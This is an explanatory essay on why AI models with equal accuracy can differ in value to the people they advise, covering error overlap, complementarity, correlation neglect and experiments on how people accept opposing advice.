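# Can equally accurate AI models differ in their value to human decision-makers, and how can comparisons hold accuracy constant?

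## What does accuracy measure, and what does a decision-maker need from a model?

People use AI models to help them make decisions about matters such as medical diagnoses, loans and bail. Typically the model recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. Developers and buyers mostly compare these models by accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. Since about 2019, researchers who study human-AI decision-making have been testing whether two models with the same accuracy are equally useful to the people who consult them.

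Suppose a doctor who reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia is choosing between two diagnostic models to check her readings. On the same 100 test X-rays, each model gave the right diagnosis 80 times. She will look at the chosen model's answer and then make the diagnosis herself. Accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either model. It also doesn't show which 20 X-rays each model got wrong, whether she would have got the same ones wrong, or what she will do when she and the model disagree. Could one model be worth more to her than the other? If so, how could anyone establish that when the usual test gives both the same score?

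### Accuracy, value and complementarity

Held-out accuracy is the share of cases not used in training that a model answers correctly. Training cases are excluded because a model can score well on them by memorising them. Two models can have the same accuracy while getting very different sets of cases right. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) trained random forests, which are collections of many small decision-tree models, on 500 cases per task and tested the trees on 50 others. One task was to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They found between 30 and 36 trees that got exactly 35 of the 50 right. From this pool they could draw advisers with identical accuracy that still disagreed about individual people.

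Held-out accuracy measures the model's performance by itself. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out that a benchmark score can't tell us what will happen once a person has the algorithm as a tool. That depends on the joint decision, which is the decision a person makes after seeing the model's output. Team accuracy is the share of joint decisions that are correct. The value of assistance is how much better the person decides with the model than without it. Suppose the model alone diagnoses 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, while a doctor would get 75 right alone and 83 with the model. The value of assistance is then eight percentage points, the difference between the doctor's two scores. The model's own accuracy affects this value only by changing what she decides.

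Mistakes and time both cost money, so percentage points are not always the right unit. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, therefore also subtract the cost of dealing with the advice, mainly the time an expert spends reconciling a recommendation with her own contrary judgement. They compare this cost to that of double reading in radiology, where a second radiologist improves accuracy but doubles the cost of a diagnosis, which is why American hospitals have not widely adopted it.

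The value of assistance can also change with use. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish a tool's effect on first use from its effect after long exposure, and they define another effect for people who lose the tool after growing used to it. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with such adaptation. A published figure for the value of assistance is therefore usually an average over the period of use that the trial covered.

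Complementarity, in which the joint decisions beat both the person alone and the model alone, is a stricter test. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that designers of human-AI teams should aim for it, and they collected earlier studies in which a model helped people but the team still did worse than the model alone. The first two rows below come from their collection. The third comes from *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* by Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), who used radiologists' readings of chest X-rays.

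| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | Value of assistance | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 23.5 points | No |
| Guessing income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% | 8 points | No |
| Reading chest X-rays | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 0.4 points | Yes |

People judging hotel reviews failed the test despite gaining more than 23 points, while the radiologists passed with a gain of less than half a point. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that complementarity is a yes-or-no verdict that ignores the size of the gain and what it took to achieve. An unskilled person with a poor model can pass if they perform badly together but worse apart. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity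 in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people generally improve with a high-performing model but, in the vast majority of cases, still do worse than the model alone.

For the doctor's purchase, the value of assistance looks like the better measure. She will make the diagnosis either way, and she wants to know which model will improve it more. Her hospital might ask whether it needs both her and the model, and complementarity is relevant to that question.

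### Who makes the decision

Most of the relevant experiments use what psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant answers alone, sees the model's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. In Tsuchiya and Baba's version, 348 participants read a short profile of a person, guessed between two possible answers about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the model's prediction with a brief explanation, and guessed and rated their confidence again.

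The first answer gives the experimenter a baseline from the same person on the same case. It also shows which cases the advice could have helped with, since, as Wolczynski and colleagues note, advice can improve a judgement only by contradicting it. All the gains therefore come from opposing advice, a recommendation that differs from the person's first answer, and presumably most of the losses do too. The baseline is imperfect because someone who knows that help is coming may put less effort into the first answer, and someone who has committed to an answer may cling to it.

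Some real tools, such as ClearRead Xray, which hundreds of institutions use, offer advice after the physician has made a first interpretation. Many driving and cybersecurity systems instead show the recommendation from the start. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used this one-stage arrangement and acknowledged that, without a first answer, it is hard to separate a participant's own reasoning from reliance on the AI. One remedy is to give each case to two people, show the advice to only one of them, and compare their errors.

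When a model advises a doctor, the outcome also depends on how the doctor reacts to the advice. Under automation, the model's answer is the decision, so two models that are right 80% of the time are interchangeable if every mistake is equally harmful. Equally accurate models can therefore differ in value largely because a person decides what to do with their answers.

It also differs from routing, which computer scientists call learning to defer, where a second model, the router, sends each case either to the first model or to a person. The first model's overall accuracy then matters less than its accuracy on the cases the router sends to it. Sun and colleagues compared these arrangements on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The model alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with the model's advice were all between 91.9% and 92.3% accurate.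 Ordinary routing was 92.0% accurate, but accuracy rose to 97.5% when the router could also send a case to a radiologist together with the model's advice.

That jump calls for some caution because the researchers pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into a single composite expert, calculated the result from existing readings without anyone working under the scheme, and reported the best of many router designs. Still, a router that knew only which condition was in question did as well as any other. This suggests that the model and the radiologists were strong on different conditions, which was not visible in the three nearly identical accuracy figures.

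Selective advice lies in between, because the person always decides but sees the model's output only on some cases. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, work out when to show it. For each case, they define the value of information as the person's expected loss without the information minus their expected loss with it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the average of this value over all cases is the value of assistance, measured in accuracy. They prove that, on a limited budget, the best policy shows the information where its value is highest and never where it is negative. The value can be negative because advice sometimes leads people to abandon correct answers. In two user studies, their learned policy did as well as or better than letting participants choose when to see the information, depending on the task.

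Two advisers can also differ in when they withhold advice, without either making more mistakes. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions of an AI adviser, neither of which gives incorrect advice. On two of eight tasks, one version displays only "No advice available." while the other recommends a correct option that the participant may not need.

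### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who say that accuracy isn't everything may mean either of two things, and the arguments for one do little for the other.

The weak claim is that equally accurate models can differ in value, and one example is enough to prove it. Suppose the doctor, working alone, also gets 80 of the 100 X-rays right, and the first model is wrong on exactly the 20 that she gets wrong. If the diagnosis is a plain yes or no, this model will always agree with her. It can make her more confident, even where she is mistaken, but it gives her no reason to change a diagnosis. The second model is equally accurate but is wrong on 20 other X-rays. It will disagree with her on 40 X-rays and be right on 20 of them, so it could change many of her diagnoses, for better or worse.

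The strong claim is that equally accurate models often differ in value by enough to matter. Invented examples can't support this claim, because it is about the models people actually build and how people respond to them. It would be false if equally accurate models mostly failed on the same cases, or if people used advice too crudely for the differences to affect their decisions. It would also have little practical interest if the differences were small compared with the benefit of a few more points of accuracy.

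There are decent reasons to doubt it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, call it well documented that humans and automation perform better together when the automation is better at separating real events from false ones. Someone could accept the weak claim and still choose models by accuracy without contradicting themselves.

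However, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much information a model's confidence scores added to people's own judgements. Across four tasks, that quantity predicted how much people improved with the model's help. This fits the idea that a decision-maker needs a model to provide information she does not already have. But four tasks are very few, and an observational comparison between tasks cannot isolate one cause. Testing the strong claim properly requires a matched-accuracy design, an experiment that compares models with the same accuracy that differ in another property.

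The question is older than today's AI. It comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, especially work on alarms in cockpits and control rooms. Wickens and Colcombe trace the study of joint human-automation performance back to Pollack and Madans in 1964. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that the best setting for an alarm alone is not the best for the alarm and its operator together. Alarm researchers also had their own version of complementarity, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports the same disappointing result, that joint performance often fell below that of the alarm system alone.

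The question moved into AI research around 2019, when Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that a team's performance also depends on whether the person knows when the model tends to be wrong. Kocielnik and colleagues compared two versions of a scheduling assistant that were both right half the time but made different kinds of mistakes, according to a summary in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022). They studied how accurate the assistant seemed and how readily people accepted it, but not whether people made better decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues went further in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), arguing that a slightly less accurate model can sometimes be the better partner.

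In the 2020 study that promoted complementarity as a goal, Bansal, Wu and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,626 participants. They chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as the people it advised. On all three tasks, people with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. But the experiments didn't compare two equally accurate models, so they don't settle the doctor's choice. An experimenter would have to test whether the doctor decides better with one such model than with the other.

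## How can two equally accurate models lead to different joint decisions?

Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 70 of 100 chest X-rays correctly, and each of two models would diagnose 80 correctly. Model A is wrong only on X-rays that she also gets wrong. Model B is wrong only on X-rays that she gets right. For each model, the X-rays fall into four cells, according to whether the doctor is right and whether the model is right:

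| | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The totals are the same for both models because the models are equally accurate, but the four cells can still differ. The doctor disagrees with model A on 10 X-rays and with model B on 50.

### The best and worst joint scores

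Assume the diagnosis is yes or no, and the doctor keeps her answer whenever the model agrees with it. Her score then depends only on what she does when the model disagrees. At best, she switches only when the model is right, so she ends up right on every X-ray that at least one of them got right, which is 80 with model A and 100 with model B. At worst, she switches only when the model is wrong, so she ends up right only on the X-rays that both of them got right, which is 70 with A and 50 with B.

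Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, call a case exploitable if only the model is right and dangerous if only the person is right. Model A has 10 exploitable cases and no dangerous ones, while model B has 30 and 20. The difference must be the same for two equally accurate models, here 10, because it equals how many more cases each model gets right than the doctor. A buyer who wants more exploitable cases at the same accuracy must therefore accept an equal increase in dangerous ones.

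The dangerous cases also make complementarity possible when the model is more accurate than the doctor. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible joint score exceeds the better party's score by the smaller of the two disagreement cells, which are the cases only the doctor gets right and the cases only the model gets right. For model A the smaller cell is empty, so the doctor and model together can never beat the model alone. For model B it holds 20 X-rays, so together they could get up to 20 more right than the model alone.

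### How far error overlap can vary

The same reasoning works for any pair of accuracies. Let h be the person's accuracy, m the model's, and x the share of cases that both get wrong. This share can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, 1 − h and 1 − m, or fall below the larger of 0 and 1 − h − m. The best possible joint score is 1 − x, and the worst is h + m − 1 + x. A lower x therefore raises the best score and lowers the worst by the same amount.

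In the doctor's case, x can range from 0 (model B) to 0.2 (model A). If the errors were independent, she and the model would both be wrong on 6 X-rays, so the ceiling would be 94 and the floor 56.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give limits on how often two parties are either both right or both wrong. That share must lie between |h + m − 1| and 1 − |h − m|, which here means between 50% and 90%. If their errors were independent, the share would be 62%. This chance level matters because accurate parties often match whatever their errors look like. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two parties who are each right 95% of the time will match on 90.5% of cases even if their errors are independent. How their errors overlap also matters less at that accuracy, because the best possible joint score can only lie between 95% and 100%.

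Researchers often summarise error overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is zero when errors are independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the conversion:

x = (1 − h)(1 − m) + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

For the doctor, ρ is 0.76 with model A and −0.33 with model B, which are the highest and lowest values possible for a model with 80% accuracy.

Measured pairs fall well inside such limits. Shi and colleagues gave people and the model Sonnet 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, so the best possible joint score was 78.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been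 wrong on 13.0%, and the best possible joint score would have been 87.0%.

Errors can be nearly independent, though. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares two fine-tuned language models, working as a pair, with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. Both sides were right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. If their errors had been independent, both sides would have been wrong on about 19 pitches.

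Models A and B are invented, extreme examples. Real models of similar accuracy may differ much less, and two leading general-purpose models may have nearly identical tables. Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini, which was about two points less accurate than Sonnet. Its best possible joint score with the same people was 76.6%, so choosing one model over the other hardly changed what people could gain. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers with quite different designs made remarkably similar errors to one another, while their errors overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict.

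### What the person does with opposing advice

With model B, the doctor could score anything from 50 to 100. Let g be the share of correct opposing advice that she accepts, and b the share of wrong opposing advice that she accepts. (In the terms of *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), g is relative AI reliance and 1 − b is relative self-reliance.) She starts from her own 70 correct answers. Model A can correct 10 of her mistakes and never misleads her, while model B can correct 30 and mislead her on 20:

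- Score with model A = 70 + 10g
- Score with model B = 70 + 30g − 20b

Model B's lead is therefore 20(g − b). Model B is more useful to her if she accepts correct opposing advice more readily than wrong opposing advice, and less useful if she does the opposite.

| How the doctor treats opposing advice | g | b | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80 | 80 |
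| Accepts half, whether correct or not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 75 |
| Accepts correct advice slightly more often | 0.6 | 0.5 | 76 | 78 |
| Accepts correct advice much more often | 0.7 | 0.3 | 77 | 85 |
| Accepts wrong advice more often | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74 | 68 |

Low error overlap helps only a person who can tell, at least a little, when opposing advice is correct. A doctor who accepts all advice gets the model's accuracy, which is the same for both models. One who accepts half of the advice without being able to judge it ends up halfway between her own accuracy and the model's, whichever model she has. The joint score is h + (1 − h − x)g − (1 − m − x)b, where h and m are the doctor's and the model's accuracy, x is the share of cases both get wrong, g is how often she accepts the model's advice when only the model is right, and b is how often she accepts it when only she is right. If h and m stay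 fixed, each case that moves out of the "both wrong" group adds g − b correct decisions on average.

Model B can lead to better joint decisions than model A without achieving complementarity. In the third row, model B is the better choice, but the joint score of 78 is below the 80 that either model would get alone. To pass 80, 30g − 20b must exceed 10. In the last row, the doctor would do better with no model, which happens with model B whenever b is more than 1.5 times g.

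The weakest assumption here is that she treats both models' advice alike. Model A contradicts her only 10 times and is always right when it does. Model B contradicts her on half of the X-rays and is wrong in 40% of those cases. If she learned to accept everything model A recommends, she would score 80. To score above 80 with model B while accepting 70% of its correct opposing advice, she would have to accept less than 55% of its wrong opposing advice. A model that rarely disagrees could lead to better joint decisions simply because people find it easier to use.

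It is also hard to raise g without raising b. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that richer interfaces led people to follow both correct and wrong advice more often. Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet. On questions that Sonnet had answered correctly by itself, people's accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the candidates than without them. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, it was 20.6% with the candidates and 36.7% without them. These differences nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused these changes, but it shows that a nearly flat average can hide a large drop in how often people correct a model's errors.

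The arithmetic is exact only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, a person and a model can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement might prompt the person to think again and find the right one. A conversation can also produce an answer that neither started with, so Guo and colleagues exclude conversations from their analysis.

Even when there are only two possible answers, agreement between the person and the model can matter. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If they work from separate evidence and both flag the same patient, the chance rises to 83.1%.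 If an equally accurate model just reproduced the doctor's flags, the chance would stay at 6.5%.

Amin and colleagues distinguish a model's stand-alone value from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information the person already has. They prove that the marginal value can be any multiple of the stand-alone value, from zero upwards.

### Shared evidence

A person and a model can fail on the same cases because they rely on the same evidence. Kong and colleagues developed a theory of this, building on earlier work by Amin and colleagues. In their theory, each case has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and a pool of cues about which is correct. Each cue is a noisy hint, and its noise is unrelated to the noise in the other cues. The person and the model each have some of the cues, and each adds up their own to get a total. The sign of the total shows which answer the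 evidence favours, and its size shows how strongly.

The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person also has. If λ is 0.5, half of the model's evidence is new to her. Each party's capability, τ, is proportional to its number of cues. Its accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a capability of about 0.91.

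Now suppose the person and the model are equally capable and she combines their totals in the best possible way. Team accuracy is then Φ(√(τ/(1 + λ))). For two parties who are each right 75% of the time, the theory gives these results:

| Share of the model's evidence that the person already has | Disagreements per 100 cases | Disagreements settled correctly | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 71% | 83% |
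| Half | 26 | 62% | 78% |
| All | 0 | – | 75% |

The model has the same accuracy in every row, yet the gain from consulting it ranges from eight points to zero. Shared evidence reduces the gain because the person and the model disagree less often, and the person settles fewer of their disagreements correctly.

The table also shows why this theory favors low overlap more than the formula with g and b does. When the two parties disagree, the person goes with the stronger total, and strong evidence is more often right. With no shared evidence, this amounts to a g of 0.71 and a b of 0.29. The theory therefore gives the person an ability to tell good opposing advice from bad, because it assumes that the model conveys the strength of its evidence and that the person understands it. A model that displays only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" doesn't convey that strength, and a person may also misjudge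 the strength of her own evidence.

Receiving only a total also lowers the person's accuracy. When she and the model share half of their cues, together they hold one and a half times as many distinct cues as either has alone, enough for an accuracy of about 80%. She reaches only 78% because she can't remove the shared cues from the model's total. If the model listed its cues, she could reach about 80%.

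Kong and colleagues show that making a model more capable is not enough to change its overlap with a person. If a model improves by picking up more cues at random from a fixed pool, its expected overlap with a given person stays the same, because that overlap is the share of the pool she already has. Equally accurate models can differ in overlap if they learn from different data or have different designs. This fits the finding that Sonnet and Gemini, presumably trained on much of the same text, offered people nearly the same potential gain.

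### Correlation neglect

The ideal decision-maker in this theory knows how much evidence she shares with the model and allows for it. But psychologists and economists have found that people often treat sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, a habit known as correlation neglect. If a doctor's judgment and a model's output are based on the same scan, and she takes their agreement as fresh confirmation, she counts the scan twice.

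In the theory, a person with complete correlation neglect who fully trusts the model adds its total to her own, so she counts the shared evidence twice. For equally capable parties, the ideal rule first multiplies each total by 1/(1 + λ), which is two-thirds when half of the evidence is shared. Only the sign of the sum determines the decision, and multiplying both totals by the same positive number doesn't change that sign. She therefore makes the same decisions as someone who follows the ideal rule, and the team accuracies of 83%, 78% and 75% apply to her as well.

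Double counting does make her overconfident. If half of the evidence is shared, a case that should leave her 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) will leave her 89% sure (odds of 8 to 1). That matters if she has to report a probability or decide whether to order another test. Double counting also lowers her accuracy when one answer is much more likely beforehand. With a rare disease, for example, she gives the evidence too much weight relative to the disease's rarity.

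Double counting also lowers accuracy when the parties are not equally capable. Suppose a model has a third of the doctor's cues and no others. It is right about 65% of the time, and she is right 75% of the time. The model can't add anything to what she has, but if she treats its total as new evidence, she counts a third of her cues twice and her accuracy drops to just under 74%. Kong and colleagues call this impairment and emphasise that a person can do worse with a model than without it. But the effect is modest, at most a little over one percentage point for someone who is right 75% of the time, unless she gives the advice more than full weight.

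Of two equally accurate models, the one that shares less evidence with the person gives higher team accuracy, even if she ignores the overlap, an error called correlation neglect. People probably don't ignore the overlap completely. Kong and colleagues could reject complete neglect when they fitted the theory to ChatBench, a data set of people answering exam questions with AI help.

### What negatively correlated errors guarantee

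The person in this theory overlooks shared evidence but knows how capable the model is. People who use a new model, or an old one on a new task, usually don't know that. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked what such people can be certain of gaining.

In this set-up, the person and the model each estimate a number, such as the size of an experiment's effect. She knows how reliable her own estimates are. She also knows how they relate to the model's, because she can easily ask it many questions and compare its answers with hers. She doesn't know how closely the model's estimates follow the truth. Estimates can be too high or too low, so if the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, the model tends to guess too low when she guesses too high.

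Byun and Wilder prove that two conditions are enough to guarantee an improvement. The model's estimates must follow the truth to at least some minimum degree, and its errors must have zero or negative correlation with hers. She can then proceed as follows:

1. She works out what the model's estimate would be if it depended only on her own.
2. She subtracts this from the model's actual estimate, which leaves the part that is new to her.
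3. She moves her own estimate by a small multiple of that new part, and chooses the multiple to suit the least informative model she considers possible.

Her average squared error falls as long as the model's true quality meets the minimum. Byun and Wilder prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project. In that case, the safe rule overrules her decision only when doing so is better even under the most pessimistic assumptions about the model. Her expected payoff can't fall, and it rises if the new part is more informative than she assumed.

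If her errors and the model's are positively correlated, she may have no guarantee. Let γ be the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible, δ the smallest covariance between the model's estimates and the truth, and n the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise. For estimates, a safe rule of this kind exists only if γ is less than δ × n. An expert whose estimates contain little noise therefore needs either a very good model or one whose errors are barely correlated with hers. She faces this restriction only because she is uncertain about the model's quality. If she knew it exactly, she could benefit from any model that added information, even one whose errors were positively correlated with hers.

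These results concern rules that a careful person could follow, but people may not follow them. The favourable condition also seems to be uncommon. Byun and Wilder tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and found that the correlation between the models' errors and people's errors was 0.96 on a forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. They then tried prompts meant to make the models think differently from people. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only a request for contrarian reasoning about the experiments made the correlation negative (−0.34).

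That request raised the squared error of the model's own predictions by 23%, but made them more useful when combined with people's predictions. When Byun and Wilder combined the two using their safe rule, the result had 6.5% less error than the best estimate from people's predictions alone, compared with 2.7% less under the ordinary prompt. The gain is small and comes from a formula, and nobody actually took the model's advice.

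## Do people decide better with a model whose mistakes differ from their own?

Settling the doctor's choice between two equally accurate models requires giving people advice from both kinds. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) came closest to doing this. It compared equally accurate decision aids, some making typical human mistakes and others making mistakes that few people would make. People preferred the aids with human-like mistakes, but their decisions improved slightly more with the other aids.

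### Human-like and reversed mistakes

The experiment used three tasks, each with 50 cases and two possible answers. Participants judged whether a speed dater wanted to see a date again, whether a criminal defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or whether the person in a photograph was over 21.

The researchers first asked 305 people, about 100 per task, to judge all 50 cases without help. On average, they were right 59% of the time about dates and defendants and 72% of the time about ages. Their answers also showed which cases people usually get wrong.

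The researchers simulated each aid by taking the list of correct answers and flipping some of them. Human-like aids were wrong on the cases that people most often got wrong, while reverse aids were wrong on the cases that people most often got right. For comparison, a third type had randomly placed errors. For each task and type of error, the researchers made one aid that was as accurate as a majority vote of the 305 people (60% for defendants, 64% for dates and 76% for ages) and another that was 84% accurate, for a total of 18 aids.

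Two defendants show how the aids differed. One was a 27-year-old man charged with domestic violence, with three prior crimes. The other was a 34-year-old woman charged with possessing cocaine, with 12 prior crimes. About nine in ten people predicted that each would commit a new crime, but only the woman did. The human-like aid also predicted that both would reoffend, so it was wrong about the man. The reverse aid predicted that neither would, so it was right about the man but wrong about the woman.

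Another 596 people then worked through the 50 cases of one task, each with a single aid. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the aid's answer and gave a final one. In the first 25 cases, they then learned whether they and the aid had been right. In the last 25, they got no feedback but gained or lost 10 cents per answer.

People accepted 43% of opposing advice from human-like aids, 31% from random aids and 26% from reverse aids. They also rated human-like aids as more useful and predictable than reverse aids, and thought they were about six percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had expected a similar result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested that a machine can be allowed to make mistakes a person might make, but must avoid ones people would find absurd.

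However, the reverse aids contradicted people's first answers in 57% of cases, compared with 26% for the human-like aids. People therefore moved towards the reverse aids' answers more often overall, even though they were more likely to reject a reverse aid's advice when it contradicted their first answer.

### The effect on accuracy

People were equally accurate before seeing any advice, whichever aid they had. After seeing it, those with reverse aids were slightly more accurate than those with human-like aids. This difference was only borderline significant, and the analysis was exploratory because Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' hypotheses were about people's perceptions and how much the advice influenced them.

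Their other results make it possible to estimate the size of the gains. Averaged over the three tasks and both levels of accuracy, people alone were right about 63% of the time and the aids about 75%. With two possible answers, this 12-point gap and the rate of disagreement determine how often opposing advice was right. A regression in the paper gives g and b, the shares of right and wrong opposing advice that people accepted, and the earlier formula then gives the gain:

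| Aid's mistakes | Right opposing advice, per 100 cases | Wrong opposing advice, per 100 cases | Right advice accepted (g) | Wrong advice accepted (b) | Estimated gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 19 | 7 | 47% | 34% | 6.5 points |
| Random | 28 | 16 | 37% | 21% | 6.9 points |
| Reverse | 34 | 22 | 36% | 12% | 9.5 points |

By this estimate, people scored three percentage points higher with the reverse aids than with equally accurate human-like ones (about 73% versus 70%). Neither kind achieved complementarity on average, because the aids alone scored 75%.

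People would probably have decided slightly worse if they had trusted the reverse aids as much as the human-like ones. If they had accepted advice from both at the same rates, they would have made an estimated four more correct changes per 100 cases with the reverse aids, but also about five more wrong ones.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence that similarity affects how well people distinguish good advice from bad. But the gap between g and b was nearly twice as wide for reverse aids as for human-like ones, and in their regression it was significantly wider for reverse aids than for random ones. This is probably because the reverse aids gave wrong advice on easy cases, where people had good reason to keep their answers. If so, the gap depends as much on which cases people and the aid disagreed about as on how people regarded the aid.

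The example of the doctor assumed that she treats both models' advice alike. That was its weakest assumption, and these rates let us relax it. Model A is wrong only where she is wrong, and model B is wrong only where she is right. Suppose she responds to model A as people responded to human-like aids, and to model B as they responded to reverse aids. She would then diagnose about 75 of 100 X-rays correctly with model A and 78 with model B. Model B would still help her more, though she would probably like model A more. A hospital that asked its doctors which model seemed more useful could therefore easily buy model A.

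The human-like aids did better on two other measures. Each piece of opposing advice from them improved accuracy more on average, and people using them came closer to the best possible score, which counts every case that either the person or the aid initially got right. People ended up right on roughly 85% of those cases with human-like aids and 75% with reverse aids, by the same estimate. These two measures matter when disagreements have a downside, such as taking up a specialist's time, but the total gain is the relevant measure for the accuracy of the decisions.

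The experiment shows that equally accurate aids can differ in value for real people, but it probably exaggerates how much real models differ. The reverse aids could not be used in practice, because building them requires the correct answers. Trained models tend to fail on cases that people also find hard. In Shi and colleagues' questions about AI oversight, either the person or the model, but not both, was right on 28% of questions with Sonnet and 27% with Gemini. These figures are close to the 26% for human-like aids and far from the 57% for reverse ones. The participants were also laypeople recruited online, and a judge who sees defendants every week may respond differently to a strange prediction.

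### Overlapping and complementary expertise

Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022), in *You Complete Me*, had participants identify shapes with the help of an AI assistant whose expertise ranged from complete overlap with the participant's to perfectly complementary. Participants guessed a shape's category, saw the assistant's guess, made a final choice and then learned whether they and the assistant had been right. As the assistant's expertise became more complementary, participants relied on it more and performed better, although their trust in it didn't always rise to match.

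This would be a matched-accuracy design only if the assistant lost as much skill with familiar shapes as it gained with unfamiliar ones. An assistant that learned new shapes without forgetting the old ones would be more accurate overall, so it would be expected to help more. Neither the project summary nor the abstract on Toyota Research Institute's website reports that overall accuracy stayed the same. The study is therefore good evidence that people can use complementary expertise, but weak evidence that it is more useful than overlapping expertise at equal accuracy.

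People relied more on a complementary assistant in this study, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept opposing advice from reverse aids. A plausible explanation is that shapes come in visible categories, so people could see what the assistant was good at. The reverse aids' mistakes followed no such pattern, so participants could notice only that the aid sometimes got obvious cases wrong.

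### Why advice wastes complementary mistakes

People usually get only part of the possible benefit from a model whose mistakes differ from their own. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed 65,840 answers from experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in which people read a model's recommendation together with an explanation. People achieved 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing the right answer when either the person or the model had it. On every question the model got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

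People miss some of the potential benefit of a model whose mistakes differ from their own because they don't like to change their minds. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined 10 data sets containing more than 41,000 human judgements, including diagnoses by dermatologists and by doctors examining the colon. When the model disagreed with a person's answer and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. If the person was right and the model was wrong, the person kept their answer 80% of the time. People resisted bad advice mainly because they resisted most advice. Since the model was right in more than 60% of the disagreements, this habit left many wrong answers uncorrected.

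People who see a model's answers before committing to their own can fail in the opposite way, by failing to make corrections they would have made unaided. This seems to have happened when Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, since those people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

The same thing happened with a more elaborate kind of help. Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could also edit Gemini's answers. People's overall accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without.

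Losing these corrections lowers the best score that people and Sonnet could reach together. Seeing the three candidates made people's mistakes more like Sonnet's. Always picking the correct answer when either the person or Sonnet had it would give a joint score of about 72% with people who had seen the candidates, compared with 78% with people who had no help.

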